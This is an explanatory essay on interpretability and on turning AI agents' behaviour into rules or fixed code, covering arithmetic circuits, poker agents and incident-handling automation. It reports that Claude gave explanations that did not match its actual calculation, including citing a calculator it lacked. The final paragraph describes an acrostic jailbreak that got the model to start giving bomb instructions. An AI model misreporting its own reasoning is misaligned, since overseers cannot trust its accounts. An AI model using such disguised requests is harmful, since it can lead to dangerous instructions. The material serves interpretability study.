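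Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a pattern that a person can describe. To check that the patterns matter, they switched off all the neurons matched to one pattern. Accuracy on the sums that fit that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and by less on other sums.

But the list of patterns doesn't explain the model's mistakes well. The sums that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less. An engineer would therefore need to know the strengths of thousands of small effects as well as the patterns. A stricter test would replace each neuron with its written description and check whether the model could still calculate.

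Kantamneni and Tegmark found a more compact rule in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them roughly as one adds hours on a clock. On a dial with ten marks, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which end at 5, the last digit of 95. The two accounts may partly overlap, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be detecting that position on the dial.

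Training on addition alone can produce a network that people understand completely. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that they fully verified a network trained to add whole numbers digit by digit. Llama3-8B, by contrast, processes 226 as a single token, so it can't directly add digit by digit.

### One sum, step by step

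In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model works along two paths at once:

- A rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
- An exact path handles only the last digits. One component responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers that end in 5.

The answer has to be near 92 and end in 5, so it is 95. If the model took the nearest number with the right last digit, the rough path's estimate could be off by almost 5 without affecting the answer. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85 instead.

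The same last-digit component also works in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of references, it helps the model predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the component adds last digits. They don't know exactly how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition, so this part of its behaviour is much less well understood than the addition itself.

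The tracing method is itself a kind of distillation. *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of the network with more interpretable components trained to imitate them, then follows the calculation through this "replacement model". A step found in this model may not exist in the original network, so experiments like the one with the year are important.

### The rule the model gives for itself

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The traced calculation did not contain this procedure. The model probably learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text and learned separately how to calculate them.

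The schoolbook method predicts every correct sum, so it has high fidelity whenever the model is right. Mistakes don't necessarily show which method the model used either. If the correct sum is 95, forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, but so does choosing the number closest to a rough estimate of 89 that ends in the correct digit, 5. The researchers could test which method the model used only by changing its internal activity.

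A model's stated steps sometimes match its calculation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it used the square root of 64, as its explanation described. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, its explanation mentioned a calculator that it didn't have. A model's explanation is therefore a hypothesis to test, like a rule that an engineer proposes after looking at a map of the policy.

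Researchers can test an agent's stated rule without looking inside the network. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker in a simulator that supplies a reference action for every decision. About a third of Haiku's interpretable errors were misapplied rules. For example, a model might state that it should stay in the hand if its chance of winning is above 25%, correctly estimate the chance at 30%, and then fold.

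When Haiku misapplied its own rule, it chose the more cautious action 99.5% of the time. A more cautious version of the rule might therefore predict Haiku's play better, but it would need testing on new hands.

### Turning repeated work into code

Engineers can also write code that repeats what an agent has done successfully, without examining how the model reaches its decisions. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes the largest deployment among the recent examples, in which agents resolve tens of thousands of incidents per month in Microsoft's cloud network. An agent first investigates each new kind of incident freely. The system can turn the procedure into fixed steps after at least ten successful runs without a safety violation, if at least 90% of them used the same sequence of actions. These steps call the model only to interpret or classify information. The system can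 remove the model entirely after at least 50 successful runs in this form, more tests and a human review.

After eight months, fixed code handled about 45% of the runs. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total bill must have fallen by about 40% or more. The comparison wasn't controlled, so other changes may have contributed.

The thresholds can also pass procedures that sometimes fail. A procedure that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and one that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Malik acknowledges that the system may promote a procedure too early. When the code fails, the system automatically brings the model back.

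Smaller projects report even larger savings. Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, estimates that having an agent repeat a five-step website task 500 times would cost about $150, compared with less than $0.10 if a model writes the steps down once and ordinary software repeats them. Even if the website changed so much that the model had to rewrite the steps ten times, the cost would be around a dollar. *Good to Go* (2026) claims 99% success and 99% fewer tokens for scheduled tasks that an agent performs once and software then replays. At that success rate, a task that runs every half hour would still fail about 14 times in its 1,440 runs each month.

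*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) connects one of an agent's tool calls to a later one only if the later call uses a value that could have come from nowhere else. Copying the order of the agent's actions isn't enough, because some of them are retries or dead ends. If an agent requests a payment of $25, and that number appears in both the user's message and an earlier search result, the record doesn't show which one the code should use, so the system marks the connection as uncertain.

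For requests for money through a payment app, El Yadouni and Li reduced 34 recorded calls to 11. The resulting code passed 15 of 21 checks on withheld cases. It failed when a case needed a step missing from the recordings, and asked for help instead of acting. For a second task, the system stopped without producing any code because the recordings didn't determine an irreversible action. They didn't measure the resources needed to produce the code, so they don't claim an overall saving.

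Two other projects produce code without closely copying a language model's actions. *Program Distillation* (2026) uses a model to write and improve programs for 27 control tasks, much as coding agents wrote flow controllers. The programs scored higher on average than networks trained with PPO, but the scores measure task performance, not how the model itself would have acted. *Trace2Policy* (2026) extracts 62 rules from the recorded decisions of human experts. The rules scored between 76.8% and 79.6% on three benchmarks when written as Python code. The paper recommends code because a model that only reads the rules may revert to its default behaviour.

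### When the words or the tools change

Fixed code depends on its tools continuing to work the same way. At Microsoft, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, so a program could no longer read the output. The program failed visibly, so the system brought the language model back to handle the new format, and later returned to fixed code.

In *Auto*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) built a system that turns an agent's decisions into small programs. They recorded 560 steps, giving the agent every input at least twice, and in 87.1% of the steps it gave exactly the same output each time. But two matching outputs are weak evidence that a step always gives the same output. If a step gave its usual answer 95% of the time and one other answer otherwise, two runs would still match about 90% of the time.

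They then ran the system on 300 customer-support tickets, adding new kinds of ticket as it ran. A guard compared each ticket's wording with that of earlier tickets. If the wording was similar enough, the compiled program sorted the ticket. Otherwise, a language model did. Costs are in millionths of a dollar. The original agent, without compiled code, would have cost 17,692.

| Guard | Model used for unfamiliar tickets | Total cost | Program's answers that differ from the intended label |
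|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | a general model | 7,770 | 48.9% |
| Stricter | a general model | 33,387 | 28.4% |
| Stricter | the original agent | 2,775 | 53.8% |

With the loose guard, the system appeared to work well while its program mislabelled almost half of the tickets it handled. For example, it labelled security problems as software bugs 32 times. The guard compares spelling rather than meaning, so a report of fraud can pass as an ordinary billing question.

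The third version was the cheapest and kept learning from new tickets, but its program's answers matched the intended labels least often. Jaber and Jaber explain that the original agent worked with only three of the six labels, and the program copied this limitation. The program matched the agent on 96.9% of the tickets seen before, but 125 of its 253 answers were for tickets that the agent had never labelled.

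None of these errors affected the next ticket, because the tickets arrived in a fixed order regardless of what the program did. In this respect, the program is more like a network that labels photographs than a flow controller. A program that repairs a computer network or moves money changes what happens next, so engineers need to test it while it acts.

### Narrow tasks and open-ended behaviour

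Fixed code makes the most sense when the same request comes up often, there are few possible actions, and failures are easy to detect and undo. The savings then justify careful testing and keeping an agent on standby. Fixed code is also easier to inspect than an agent and gives the same result each time, while an agent's results may vary.

Repetition alone doesn't guarantee that an agent's behaviour can be turned into code. In one of Jaber and Jaber's tasks, the agent extracted information from text, and its outputs were identical every time. Their system still couldn't turn the task into code, because none of its methods could build the kind of structured record the agent produced. Better tools could probably fix this.

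Summarising tickets is a more fundamental problem. The agent gave the same summary each time in only 17.5% of the recorded steps. A compiled version passed the test with 20 tickets, when another language model judged 85% of its summaries equivalent to the agent's, but with 40 tickets the figure fell to 42.5%. Such a drop would be expected from a program that mostly memorises answers, since a real rule for summarising should keep working as the inputs become more varied.

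A compact rule for everything a language model does seems much less likely. An instruction many pages earlier can change the right response to the latest message, so the rule can't depend only on nearby text. Vague principles can cover more situations, but they leave most decisions to whoever interprets them. Even basic arithmetic in Llama3-8B involves thousands of neurons with their own patterns.

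A broad rule such as "the model refuses to explain how to make a bomb" can still describe ordinary behaviour well. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally refuses. But when a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words, the model spelled it out and began to give instructions before it stopped. Researchers found that it had produced the letters separately, without first combining them into the idea of a bomb. To predict this failure, the rule would have to include how the model recognises a dangerous request.
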